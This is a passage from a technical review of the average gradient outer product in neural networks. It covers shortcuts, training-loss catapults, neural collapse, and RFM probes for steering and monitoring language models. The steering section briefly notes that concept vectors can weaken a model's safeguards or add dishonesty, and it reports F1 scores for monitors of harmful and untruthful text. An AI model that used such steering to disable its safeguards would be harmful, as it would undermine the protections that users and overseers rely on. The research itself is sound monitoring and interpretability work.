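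Two other accounts explain simplicity bias without gradients. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) finds that networks prefer some cues to others that are equally valid, such as colour to orientation, and attributes this to the larger share of possible weight settings that implement the simple cues. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, in which a complex feature is favoured only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than its own extra length. More data increases this saving, so learners should move from shortcuts to complex features as data grows, and networks did so on a partly synthetic benchmark. If the shortcut predicts the labels perfectly, as the digits did, the complex feature saves nothing and more data should not help.

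All of these influences affect the AGOP by changing the predictor. The low-degree preference provides part of the missing explanation, but it comes from the kernel or the network and its training, not from the ansatz.

### Finding and removing shortcuts

In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) tested how well the diagonal of the AGOP locates the pixels that matter. Each image was 8 pixels square and contained a four-pixel shape that determined its class. The score measured the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the shape, and a random map scored about 0.06. When the shape changed the background by multiplication, the AGOP diagonal scored 0.337, while integrated gradients, a standard method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, scored 0.048. When the shape could appear anywhere, integrated gradients did better, scoring 0.540 to the AGOP diagonal's 0.080. Averaging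 over images blurs a cue that moves, so the method is better suited to images where the cue stays in place, such as those with a star in a fixed corner or aligned faces, than to most photographs.

On rendered scenes of objects, the AGOP diagonal scored 0.149, barely above the 0.130 of a random map. Katakam also included images with a spurious background for each class, but the classifiers got only about half of them right, so this test couldn't show whether the AGOP detects shortcuts.

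Nobody seems to have published a method that uses the AGOP to remove spurious features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) comes closest. Its method trains a network, collects the top singular directions of its weights, and trains again with those directions projected out of every gradient step. Repeating this for several rounds made the network learn a wider range of features on a task with extreme simplicity bias. If the ansatz holds, the top input directions of a layer's weights are also the top eigenvectors of its AGOP, so the AGOP should give a similar procedure. Either version would also remove a genuine feature if it were the strongest, so someone still has to decide which features to trust.

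### Spikes in the training loss

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may also affect reliance on shortcuts. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) argues that large rates reduce this reliance. Large rates also produce spikes in the training loss, which some researchers connect with the AGOP.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates these spikes with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², whose minima lie along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The curvature across this valley is w₁² + w₂², and gradient descent is unstable when the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.25, the limit is 8. If training starts at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.3, the curvature is 9.09, so each step overshoots the valley floor by more than the last, and the loss climbs from 0.005 to 0.40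 in twelve steps. The loss then falls back toward zero, completing what is called a catapult, and the weights settle near 2.55 and 0.39, where the curvature is 6.7.

The catapult also makes the two layers more balanced. Each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²r², where η is the learning rate and r is the error w₁w₂ − 1. Gradient flow would keep this difference constant, but a spike makes r large, which shrinks the difference. In linear networks, balance makes the ansatz exact.

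*Catapults in SGD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that the loss spikes common in SGD are catapults. The stability limit on the learning rate depends on the batch, so a rate that is safe for most batches can be too high for a few. In one test, they doubled the input and label of a single training example, which cut that example's limit to a quarter of its former value, and the loss spiked only when that example came up. In three other networks, the learning rate was above the batch's limit in 95 to 97 per cent of the steps at which the training loss rose. The paper doesn't report how often the rate was above the limit when the loss fell, and readers would need that to judge these figures.

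They then measured AGOP alignment, the cosine similarity between the network's AGOP and the target's EGOP. For the target x₁x₂ with 100 Gaussian inputs and 2,000 examples, smaller batches caused more catapults and gave these results:

| Batch size | Test loss | AGOP alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 (all the data) | 0.74 | 0.81 |

A constant prediction would have a test loss of about 1, so the network explained about a quarter of the variance with full batches and more than half with batches of five. Repeatedly raising the learning rate during full-batch training also caused several catapults, and both alignment and test performance improved as the number of catapults grew.

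Two controls support the explanation. With a learning rate 20 times smaller, batch size made little difference, but the smaller rate also reduces the other effects of random batches, so this control doesn't isolate the effect of catapults. For a target that depends equally on all directions, catapults improved neither alignment nor test loss. Small initial weights gave better alignment and lower test loss than multiple catapults did. The networks trained with catapults had started at the scale that favours lazy training, and catapults seem to be one of the ways to leave that regime.

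On real images the target's EGOP is unknown, so Zhu and colleagues used the AGOP of a more accurate network. Alignment then measures resemblance to that network, including any shortcuts it has learned. For example, alignment would be high if both networks detected lipstick from the eyes.

Later work weakens the case that loss spikes are generally beneficial. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes transformer experiments in which test loss fell after some spikes but stopped improving after others, although training had crossed the stability limit in every case. It is not yet known whether the spikes in large language-model training are catapults. The largest training run described in *K2-Horizon* (2026) was of a model with 375 billion parameters. In its first phase, 69 per cent of the spike episodes were on branches that the developers discarded when they went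 back to an earlier checkpoint, so those spikes can't have helped the finished model, whether or not they were catapults.

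## Neural collapse and low-rank weights

By the end of training, the last hidden layer of a classifier often keeps almost nothing about a training image except its class. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and named it neural collapse. The ansatz may explain it, because if each layer amplifies the directions that affect the output, differences within a class should fade from layer to layer.

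### What collapses

Two measurements matter most here. The first compares the variation within classes with the variation between them. Let Σ_W be the covariance of the last-layer vectors around their class means, and Σ_B the covariance of the class means around the global mean. The ratio

tr(Σ_W) / tr(Σ_B)

goes to zero as each class contracts to a point.

The second measures how evenly the class means are spaced. To compute it, one subtracts the global mean from each class mean and scales the results to length one. If K such vectors add up to zero and every pair has the same inner product c, then K + K(K − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1). Three such vectors are then 120 degrees apart, and ten are about 96 degrees apart. Perpendicular class means of equal length also produce this arrangement once their global mean is subtracted. In full neural collapse, the last layer's weight vectors also line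 up with the class means.

### Features as free variables

Most theory of neural collapse uses the unconstrained features model. It discards the network up to the last hidden layer and treats that layer's vectors hᵢ as free variables, which one chooses together with the last weight matrix W to minimise

Σᵢ loss(Whᵢ, yᵢ) + a penalty on ‖W‖² and on each ‖hᵢ‖².

For a fixed W, each hᵢ appears only in its own loss and its own penalty. The vectors for examples with the same label therefore solve the same minimization problem, and for the usual losses that problem has a single solution, so the vectors are equal. Theorists have also proved, with longer arguments, that the class means are equally spaced for both squared error and cross-entropy.

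This argument doesn't use the inputs, so the model would predict the same collapse if someone shuffled the photographs' labels. In *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, Kothapalli and Tirer (2024) looked for a theory that takes the data into account. They first tried the fixed kernel of lazy training. For two well-separated classes of one-dimensional Gaussian data, they proved that this kernel gives about the same expected variation ratio as the kernel of the untrained network. In higher dimensions it often gave less collapse. A kernel that adapts to the data gave more, at least with eight or more input dimensions and 512 or more examples. This suggests that collapse depends on feature learning.

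### Deep RFM

*Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) studies collapse in Deep RFM, which builds a network one layer at a time.

1. Scale every example's vector to length one.
2. Fit a kernel machine that predicts the labels from these vectors.
3. Compute its AGOP, M, and multiply every vector by M^(1/2).
4. Multiply the results by a matrix of random weights and apply a nonlinearity, either ReLU or a cosine. The output is the input to the next layer.

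Deep RFM never trains its random weights. If there are enough of them, a layer's combined weights have an NFM close to a multiple of M, so Deep RFM satisfies the ansatz with s = 1 by construction.

Beaglehole and colleagues ran Deep RFM on 50,000 images each from CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN. In every layer they measured the variation ratio and the spacing of the class means, after the AGOP step and again after the random map. After 18 layers, the inner products between centred, normalised vectors were close to 1 within a class and −1/9 between classes, as full collapse requires. This happened even on SVHN, where some classes are much larger than others.

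The AGOP step produced all of the improvement in the variation ratio, and the random map made the ratio slightly worse. Beaglehole and colleagues attribute the worsening to ReLU moving points apart, but the formula they cite implies that ReLU moves them closer together. Two unit vectors at an angle θ have an expected inner product of (sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/π after a random ReLU layer. The squared distance between vectors 10 degrees apart shrinks by 4 per cent, while that between perpendicular vectors shrinks by 32 per cent. The ratio rises because distances between classes shrink by a larger proportion than distances within them.

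### Why the AGOP step collapses the data

Suppose the predictor is linear, f(x) = βᵀx, and fits the training labels exactly. Its AGOP is ββᵀ. After multiplication by the square root of this matrix, two training examples x and x′ have the inner product

xᵀββᵀx′ = f(x)ᵀf(x′) = yᵀy′.

With one-hot labels, this is 1 for examples of the same class and 0 otherwise. A single layer therefore contracts each class to a point and makes the class means perpendicular.

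The paper's first theorem extends this to kernels that are nearly linear. On the training data, the predictor's kernel matrix is XᵀX + λ̂I, where the columns of X are the examples, and the random map produces a similar matrix with λ_map in place of λ̂. If λ̂ is small enough compared with λ_map, each layer shrinks the distance between the table of inner products and full collapse by a constant factor, up to a small error. The random map worsens the ratio, but it still helps because it makes the examples easier for the next predictor to separate linearly.

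The theorem explains why the AGOP step can cause collapse, but it doesn't apply to the experiments. It requires at least as many dimensions as examples, and the experiments had 50,000 examples and at most 4,096 random features. It also requires λ̂ to shrink as the number of examples grows. With λ_map = 1 and 50,000 examples, λ̂ would have to be below a constant divided by 200,000.

A second theorem covers minimising the ridge regression objective over the kernel matrix and the regression weights together. Among kernel matrices with ones on the diagonal and no negative entries, the optimal one has a similarity of 1 between examples in the same class and 0 between examples in different classes. Beaglehole and colleagues argue informally that an RFM approximately solves this problem through its choice of M.

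Both theorems depend less on the data than the paper's motivation suggests. The first holds for any labels, including shuffled ones. The second treats the kernel matrix as a free variable, much as the unconstrained features model treats the features. Running Deep RFM on shuffled labels would show how much its collapse depends on the images.

### The singular-vector experiment

In an ordinary network, either the weight matrix or the nonlinearity could reduce the variation within classes. To see which one does, Beaglehole and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as W = USVᵀ, where SVᵀ stretches the input and U then applies a rotation that leaves the variation ratio unchanged. They measured the ratio at the layer's input, after SVᵀ, and after U and the ReLU.

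The experiments used fully connected networks with five hidden layers, and versions of VGG-11 and ResNet18 with five fully connected layers added at the end, on the same three datasets. Most of the reduction in the ratio came from SVᵀ, and ReLU changed it little. The nonlinearity is still necessary because the networks could not fit the labels without it.

This connects collapse to the NFM, which equals VS²Vᵀ. After multiplication by W, the variation ratio is exactly

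tr(NFM · Σ_W) / tr(NFM · Σ_B),

where Σ_W and Σ_B now describe the layer's input. For example, if the class means differ only along x₁ and the members of each class differ only along x₂, the NFM diag(4, 1) reduces the ratio to a quarter. With the AGOP in place of the NFM, the numerator measures how strongly the output responds to differences within a class. A good classifier should respond weakly to them, so if the ansatz holds, the layer should suppress them.

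The evidence for this last step is weaker. The average Pearson correlation between the NFM and the square root of the AGOP was 0.74 for both the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and the fully connected network on MNIST. Beaglehole and colleagues compare this with about 0.04 for unrelated random eigenvectors, but that baseline does not account for the correlation that arises because both matrices contain W. The correlation also depends mainly on the largest eigenvalues, while collapse depends on how small the NFM is along the within-class directions. A more direct test would be to put the square root of the AGOP into the formula above and see whether the ratio falls as far as it does with the actual weights.

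The networks started from small weights, with a scale of 0.2 or 0.3 in the intermediate layers. Large random weights would amplify all directions about equally and let much of the within-class variation through. But with small starting weights, the class means became evenly spaced only in the last layer. Earlier studies, which used larger starting weights, had also found even spacing in intermediate layers. In trained networks, the AGOP account therefore helps to explain the contraction of classes but not the spacing of their means. Beaglehole and colleagues attribute the lack of even spacing in intermediate layers to a bias toward low-rank weights.

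### Low-rank weights

The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent input directions to which the layer responds. Under the ansatz, the rank of the AGOP limits this number. As in a multi-index model, the AGOP has rank at most r if the rest of the network depends on only r combinations of the layer's inputs. If the rest of the network is linear, its Jacobian is the same everywhere and has one row per output, so the AGOP's rank is also at most the number of outputs. For a nonlinear function, the rank can exceed the number of outputs. For example, x₁x₂ has one output, but its AGOP has rank two.

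Since AGOP = WᵀKW, the rank of the AGOP cannot exceed that of W. Under the ansatz the two ranks are equal, because a positive power of the AGOP has the same rank as the AGOP. A layer that satisfies the ansatz exactly therefore maps to zero every direction that doesn't affect the output. If the ansatz holds only approximately, W can still have many small singular values.

Balance between layers can explain low rank without the AGOP. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) sketches the argument for a two-layer linear network. The last weight matrix has one row per class, so its rank is at most the number of classes. Small starting weights keep the two layers nearly balanced, so the first layer and the features have the same rank. Balance also makes the ansatz exact in linear networks, so we can't use low rank to distinguish the two explanations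 there.

Low rank can also conflict with even spacing. Ten perpendicular class means need ten dimensions, but ten points on a circle need only two, and a later ReLU layer with biases can still separate each point from the others. *CÆNL* (2026), which uses neural collapse as a training target, summarises work finding that, in a deep version of the unconstrained features model, such lower-rank solutions sometimes have a lower regularised loss than full collapse in every layer. A follow-up proved that the best solutions of certain regularised ResNets and transformers approach collapse as depth grows.

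### Balance and weight decay

Boix-Adsera and colleagues list neural collapse and low rank among the known consequences of first-order optimality, the condition from which FACT is derived. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) proves collapse for networks that end in at least two linear layers. If the network fits the labels, the last hidden layer's features can differ within a class only in directions that the final weight matrix maps to zero. If the last two layers are also balanced, the second-to-last layer produces no output in those directions, so the differences vanish.

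Adding linear layers makes the class means more evenly spaced. Suppose the linear layers together stretch one direction 16 times as much as another. With four balanced layers, each stretches it only twice as much. As the number of layers grows, this per-layer ratio approaches 1, and the class means become perpendicular.

Jacot and colleagues prove that gradient descent with weight decay produces both the fit and the balance. The proof assumes a smooth nonlinearity, suitable starting weights and a first layer with at least as many neurons as there are training examples. Unlike the unconstrained features model, the proof covers training the whole network.

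### Which observations could separate the accounts

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves that collapse can occur without weight decay in a two-layer ReLU network, which rules out any account of collapse that requires weight decay. The result holds when inputs have positive inner products within classes and negative ones between classes, and training starts from small, balanced weights. Each class collapses onto a line instead of a point, because a single hidden layer can't always remove differences in length.

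Their formulas also show that collapse doesn't require the ansatz. Suppose two classes have equal margins and nearly perpendicular maximum-margin directions, and one class contains 90 per cent of the examples. In the limit, the network's weights amplify the two directions equally, but the AGOP is an average over examples, so the larger class's direction counts about nine times as much in it. No positive power of the AGOP matches the NFM, yet both classes collapse. The two matrices still have the same null space, which may be all that collapse requires.

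In practice, weight decay matters a great deal. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained about 3,900 networks and found that it was necessary for collapse in runs of realistic length. The way an optimiser applies it also matters. SGD and Adam, as used here, add the decay term to the gradient ("coupled" decay), while SGDW and AdamW shrink the weights in a separate step. These are the final values for a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, with lower values indicating more collapse:

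| Optimiser | Within-class variation | Uneven spacing | Misalignment of weights and class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Zhao and colleagues explain part of the difference through the sum of the last layer's weight vectors, which must go to zero in full collapse. The cross-entropy gradients for these vectors add up to zero, so under SGD only weight decay changes the sum, which shrinks exponentially. Adaptive optimisers rescale each entry of the gradient, so the updates no longer cancel. Zhao and colleagues prove that the sum doesn't go to zero for a simplified version of AdamW.

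This pattern favours an account based on stationarity, because FACT assumes that the weights are at a critical point of the loss plus the penalty, and AdamW does not in general converge to one. But AdamW still reduced the within-class variation by 97 per cent from its starting value. Its results were worst for spacing and alignment, which the AGOP account explains least well. Comparing the NFM and the AGOP in these networks could show that satisfying the ansatz is not enough for full collapse. This would follow if the two matched as closely under AdamW as under Adam.

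Timing could provide another test, because the AGOP begins to match the weights much earlier than FACT does. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, found that collapse occurs when the average length of the last-layer vectors reaches a value specific to the architecture and dataset. Weight decay changed how fast training reached this value but hardly changed the value itself, and too much weight decay prevented collapse. When Rupa multiplied the vectors by 0.3 or by 3 and resumed training, their average length returned to the same value. Tracking the AGOP and FACT in such runs would show which matches the weights when the classes begin to contract.

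## Finding and steering concepts in language models

Neural collapse leaves a classifier's last layer with little information beyond the class. A language model has to keep much more, because the next word can depend on the subject, language and tone of the text. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each such concept has its own direction in the model's activations, the vectors that one layer passes to the next. Researchers look for the direction with a probe, a small predictor trained to detect the concept from the activations. They can then steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it generates text.

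Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use an RFM as the probe in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which *Science* published in February 2026.

### From a probe to a concept vector

Suppose the concept is a fear of marriage. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect a few hundred prompts and add to half of them an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. Label these prompts 1 and the others 0.
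2. Run every prompt through the language model. In each block (an attention layer followed by a small fully connected network), record the activation vector h at one of the last tokens.
3. For each block, train an RFM to predict the label from h.
4. Take the top eigenvector v of the RFM's AGOP, scaled to length one, as that block's concept vector.
5. Fix the sign of v, since v and −v are equally good eigenvectors. Compute v·h for every prompt and reverse v if these numbers correlate negatively with the labels.

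Steering replaces h with h + εv in nearly every block and at every token. A positive ε strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Monitoring projects each block's activations onto one or a few of the leading eigenvectors, then trains a second predictor on the projections from all blocks. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding and steering a concept takes fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one graphics processor.

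The AGOP in step 4 is computed from gradients of the probe's predicted label with respect to h, not from gradients of the language model's output. The ansatz relates a layer's weights to the gradients of the network that contains it, so testing it here would require the neural feature matrix of a layer in the language model and the AGOP of the language model's output. The procedure computes neither. Monitoring is a success of RFMs as probes, although Boix-Adsera and colleagues list it among the successes of the ansatz. These probes could work just as well on a language model that violated the ansatz in every layer.

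### What a difference of means can miss

The simplest concept vector is the average activation on prompts with the concept minus the average on prompts without it. Another common method pairs each prompt that has the concept with a random one that lacks it, subtracts their activations, and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences are largest overall.

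Both can fail when the concept has a nonlinear effect. Suppose that h₁ is 0 without the concept and either 2 or −2 with it, equally often, while h₂ is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 3. Both averages are zero, so their difference is zero too. The paired differences have a mean square of 4 along h₁ and 18 along h₂, so PCA selects the noise. A nonlinear probe can learn

f(h) = h₁²/4,

which is 1 with the concept and 0 without it. Its gradient is (h₁/2, 0), so the AGOP is diag(½, 0) and its top eigenvector points along h₁.

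This direction is better for monitoring than for steering. The values of h₁ do not correlate with the label, so step 5 cannot determine the direction's sign. Adding 2 to h₁ would create the concept in a prompt that lacks it but remove it from a prompt where h₁ is −2.

Beaglehole and colleagues recommend RFMs for nonlinear cases like this one and for concepts that depend on several directions. A monitor can use several eigenvectors, but their steering method uses only the first.

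Detection and steering can require different directions even when both are linear. Suppose a concept shifts the activations (h₁, h₂) by (2, 2), and the noise has a standard deviation of ½ along h₁ and 10 along h₂. The activations with and without the concept are then 4 standard deviations apart along h₁ but only 0.2 apart along h₂, so the best linear probe weights h₁ 400 times as heavily as h₂. Adding a multiple of the probe's direction therefore changes h₁ but barely changes h₂. With enough data, the difference of means is close to (2, 2), so adding it reproduces the shift in both coordinates.

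Beaglehole and colleagues give a similar example and call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question. A probe that tells English from Chinese finds a direction that makes a model translate. There is no obvious reason why it should, because the two languages use different characters and telling them apart is trivial.

### Steering results

The *Science* paper covers 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, kinds of expert, and places that someone might love. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives a fear of buttons, a medievalist and a fan of Boston as examples. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers used open models, including some of the largest Llama and DeepSeek models, and could not test closed ones such as Claude. Beaglehole and colleagues report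 that concept vectors transfer well between human languages, and according to UC San Diego, the method also worked in Chinese and Hindi. The method can also weaken a model's safeguards.

The 2025 preprint compares five ways of finding the vector on two translation tasks, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The first task was to steer the model into rewriting Python programs in JavaScript, and GPT-4o rated the results. RFM vectors got the best ratings overall. Linear and logistic regression also did better than the difference of means and PCA, and PCA produced no valid translations. The researchers ran 15 of the programs with top ratings. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the other did so after they removed a stray brace. The second task was to translate sentences into Mandarin, German or Spanish, and all five methods got similar ratings.

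Another experiment trained the RFM on numerical labels, the one-to-five star ratings of Amazon reviews. Changing ε then moved the average rating across the scale in reviews of 100 items generated by the language model, including moderately good and moderately bad ratings.

The preprint also steers Llama toward either Isaac Newton, the physicist, or Cam Newton, the American football player. When asked whether Newton was born in America, Llama steered with the RFM's Cam vector said that Cameron Newton was born in Atlanta. With the linear regression vector, it invented a football player called Dwayne "The Rock" Newton. These answers illustrate a difference in quality, but a few chosen examples don't show how often it occurs. The RFM-steered answers also contained errors, such as giving Isaac Newton's birth year as 1646, when the unsteered model had correctly given 1643.

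### Monitoring harmful, toxic and untruthful text

For monitoring, Beaglehole and colleagues compared probes on three public datasets by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that should have been flagged) and recall (the share of texts that should have been flagged that actually were). In the table, probes "with an RFM" used an RFM in at least one stage, and the others were linear or logistic. The last column gives the scores of the language model itself when asked to judge the text.

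| Content to detect | Model | Best probe with an RFM | Best probe without | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Llama 8B | 0.815 | 0.798 | 0.575 |
| Harmful | Llama 70B | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.426 |
| Harmful | Gemma 9B | 0.788 | 0.759 | 0.023 |
| Toxic | Llama 8B | 0.729 | 0.687 | 0.426 |
| Toxic | Llama 70B | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.588 |
| Toxic | Gemma 9B | 0.705 | 0.710 | 0.588 |
| Untruthful | Llama 8B | 0.890 | 0.887 | 0.845 |
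| Untruthful | Llama 70B | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.892 |
| Untruthful | Gemma 9B | 0.888 | 0.885 | 0.887 |

For harmful and toxic text, reading the activations worked much better than asking the model, but for untruthful text it worked only slightly better. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the RFM. Using an RFM raised the score by 0.017 to 0.042 in four of the nine rows and changed it by at most 0.005 in the other five. The best design also varied from row to row, so anyone choosing one design in advance would score a little lower than the results in the table.

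GPT-4o scored 0.127 on harmful text, 0.544 on toxic text and 0.899 on untruthful text. A score of 0.127 means that at least one of precision and recall was below 13 per cent, so GPT-4o as prompted was a weak baseline on harmful text. It may have had an advantage on the untruthful texts, many of which came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model built for the toxicity dataset scored 0.772, higher than any of the probes.

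On the FAVA dataset, the probes detected hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) better than LLM-Check, a recent method designed for that purpose.

### How much the RFM adds

A later study, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, makes it possible to separate the RFM's contribution from that of other choices. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) reran all 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B with five methods. The steered model answered five questions for each concept, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed the concept.

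They also varied the token at which they recorded the activations. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the label for the next speaker, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the label, and a line break. The original work had used the closing marker in every block. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, for each block, whichever of the four gave the most attention to the added instruction. These are the percentages of questions on which steering succeeded:

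| Method | Closing marker | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3 | 78.2 |
| Logistic regression | 44.6 | 69.7 |
| Difference of means | 42.1 | 74.4 |
| PCA | 40.9 | 73.8 |
| Linear regression | 40.2 | 50.8 |

The RFM scored highest with both choices of token, but its gain from changing the token was much larger than its lead over the other methods. A difference of means with well-chosen tokens did much better than an RFM with the original token. With the chosen tokens, almost all of the RFM's lead over the difference of means came from the expert concepts, where it scored 78.6 per cent against 61.0. Over the other four classes, the RFM averaged 78.1 per cent and the difference of means 77.7. So for most of these concepts, the difference of means steered about as well as the RFM, without using the AGOP or a nonlinear probe.

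The best fixed token depended on the class of concept. With RFM vectors, steering toward fears succeeded on 74.5 per cent of questions with the opening marker and 10.3 per cent with the closing one. For moods, the closing marker did better, with 99.0 per cent against 72.5 per cent for the opening one. A concept may therefore seem impossible to steer toward only because its vector was extracted badly.

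Davarmanesh and colleagues also changed the labels. An instruction to act as someone afraid of snakes affects the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", yet both prompts normally get the label 1. Replacing the 1 with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction raised the RFM's success rate to 94.8 per cent and linear regression's to 83.5 per cent. Regression methods in general have the practical advantage that they can use graded labels, which the difference of means and PCA, as defined here, cannot.

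The graded labels were less reliable on larger models. With 400 prompts per concept, they raised success on Llama 3.3 70B from 74.7 to 83.0 per cent but lowered it on Llama 3.1 70B from 83.0 to 72.5. With 1,200 prompts, they raised success on both models, to 85.9 and 84.3 per cent respectively, still below the 94.8 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Beaglehole and colleagues had found that newer and larger models were more steerable, but that ranking may depend on how one extracts the vectors.

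Both studies share authors with the work that introduced RFMs, so research on other steering methods is a useful outside comparison. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, note that changing weights or activations is often less effective than prompting, though Beaglehole and colleagues report that steering did better than standard prompting on some tasks. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* compares six ways of adding vectors to change a model's personality traits, and finds that vectors computed as differences of means did better than an established prompting method when the model wrote freely.

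Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions without labels, so that each activation is a combination of only a few of them. A benchmark of steering methods found sparse autoencoders among the least effective, according to *The Eiffel Tower Llama*. They may be more useful for removing noise from concept vectors found by other methods. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one to keep only the dictionary entries that best separate prompts with and without the concept. This raised the steering success of linear probes and differences of means by 4 to 16 per cent.

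### Strength, context and layer

The strength ε must be large enough to change the answer but small enough to keep it coherent. The usable range depends heavily on the model. With ordinary labels, Davarmanesh and colleagues tried values from 0.55 to 0.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.40 to 0.45 for the 70-billion-parameter Llamas, and from 15 to 21 for Qwen2.5 32B. The vectors all have length one, so values of ε can't be compared directly across models.

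The 512-concept benchmark's scores are also optimistic because, for each question, it tries every steering strength ε and keeps the best result. If each of six strengths had an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a passing answer, the benchmark would record success on 47 per cent of questions. A user, who has to choose ε before seeing the answer, would do worse. This affects all five methods in the table, so it matters more for the absolute scores than for their order. The extra strengths don't explain the benefit of graded labels, because giving the ordinary labels the same wider range hardly changed their average score.

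Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the strength depend on the text. They keep the concept vector v but replace ε with

ε(h) = c·h + b,

where gradient descent learns the vector c and the number b for each block from ten example prompts with the desired answers. On 11 tasks and four models, this had a higher average success than a fixed strength, whether v came from an RFM, logistic regression or a difference of means. It can even steer two parts of one answer in opposite directions, making one field of a structured reply positive and another negative. A fixed strength can't do that.

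The steering method also matched or outperformed ReFT and LoRA, two common methods of light fine-tuning, when examples were scarce. The comparison isn't entirely even, because ReFT and LoRA used only the ten examples, while the steering method also used up to 200 labelled prompts to find v. Such labels are much easier to collect than full answers, though.

When the steering strength was learned, a random direction or a single neuron in each block could steer the model on several tasks, although usually less well than a probe's direction. The directions that ReFT and LoRA learned steered well but detected the concept only slightly better than random directions did. A direction can therefore steer toward a concept without detecting it reliably. Hsu and colleagues found that the probes' directions both steered and detected well, which is useful for anyone who wants to inspect a model as well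 as control it.

The choice of which blocks to steer matters less than one might expect. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering every block but the first worked best. In the larger Llama, steering about 70 of the 80 blocks worked best, but steering half of them gave similar results if those were the blocks where tokens attended significantly to the instruction.

### One vector, four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) presents a counterexample to the expectation that adding more of a direction that represents a concept gives more of the same concept. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a language model toward a different task at each of four strengths, and toward only that task. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment.

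This is possible because the later layers are nonlinear. As ε grows, h + εv moves along a straight line, but the network's response can rise and fall along the way. Three ReLUs are enough for a response that exists only around one strength:

[ε − 1]₊ − 2[ε − 2]₊ + [ε − 3]₊

is zero up to ε = 1, climbs to 1 at ε = 2, and is zero again from ε = 3 onward. Four such bumps in different places would let one vector control four behaviours.

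In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer toward a different task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task. Beaglehole and colleagues had combined concepts by adding vectors, for instance one for poetic style and one for dishonesty. Adding vectors therefore combines their concepts in some cases, but one can't assume that it does in general.

One could object that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural because they were trained to produce exactly this behaviour. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is an odd object too, that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than differences of means, and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it. I find this reply only partly convincing. The experiments show that a direction's meaning can change with steering strength, but not that this happens with directions found by probes, and Hewitt accepts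 that some directions may behave linearly. The star-rating experiment is evidence that at least one RFM vector behaves linearly over the range of strengths tested.

For most RFM vectors, it is not known whether the vector keeps its meaning as the steering strength changes. The 512-concept benchmark measures only whether the intended concept appears at the most favourable strength. Answering the question would require scoring the answers at every strength for other concepts as well.

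## Whether the gradient outer product causes feature learning or describes it

An RFM can find useful directions in a language model whether or not the model learned them through its own AGOP. Radhakrishnan and colleagues make the stronger claim that "neural feature learning occurs by implementing the average gradient outer product". If the AGOP causes feature learning in this sense, giving it to a learner should produce the features, and preventing a network from using it should stop them from forming. We should also be able to use the AGOP to predict something about learning that we couldn't already determine from the trained function.

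*Feature learning as alignment* makes the weaker claim in its subtitle, which calls the phenomenon "a structural property of gradient descent". On this view, gradient descent produces the features through some mechanism other than the AGOP, and the match between the NFM and the AGOP is a by-product. Both claims predict that the two matrices will be highly correlated in trained networks, so only interventions can distinguish the claims.

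### Freezing the first layer

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks, each with two hidden ReLU layers, to detect glasses in CelebA photographs. They kept the first layer of one network at its random starting weights and trained every layer of the other. Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but the fully trained network had a significantly lower test error, and its first-layer NFM came to highlight the glasses.

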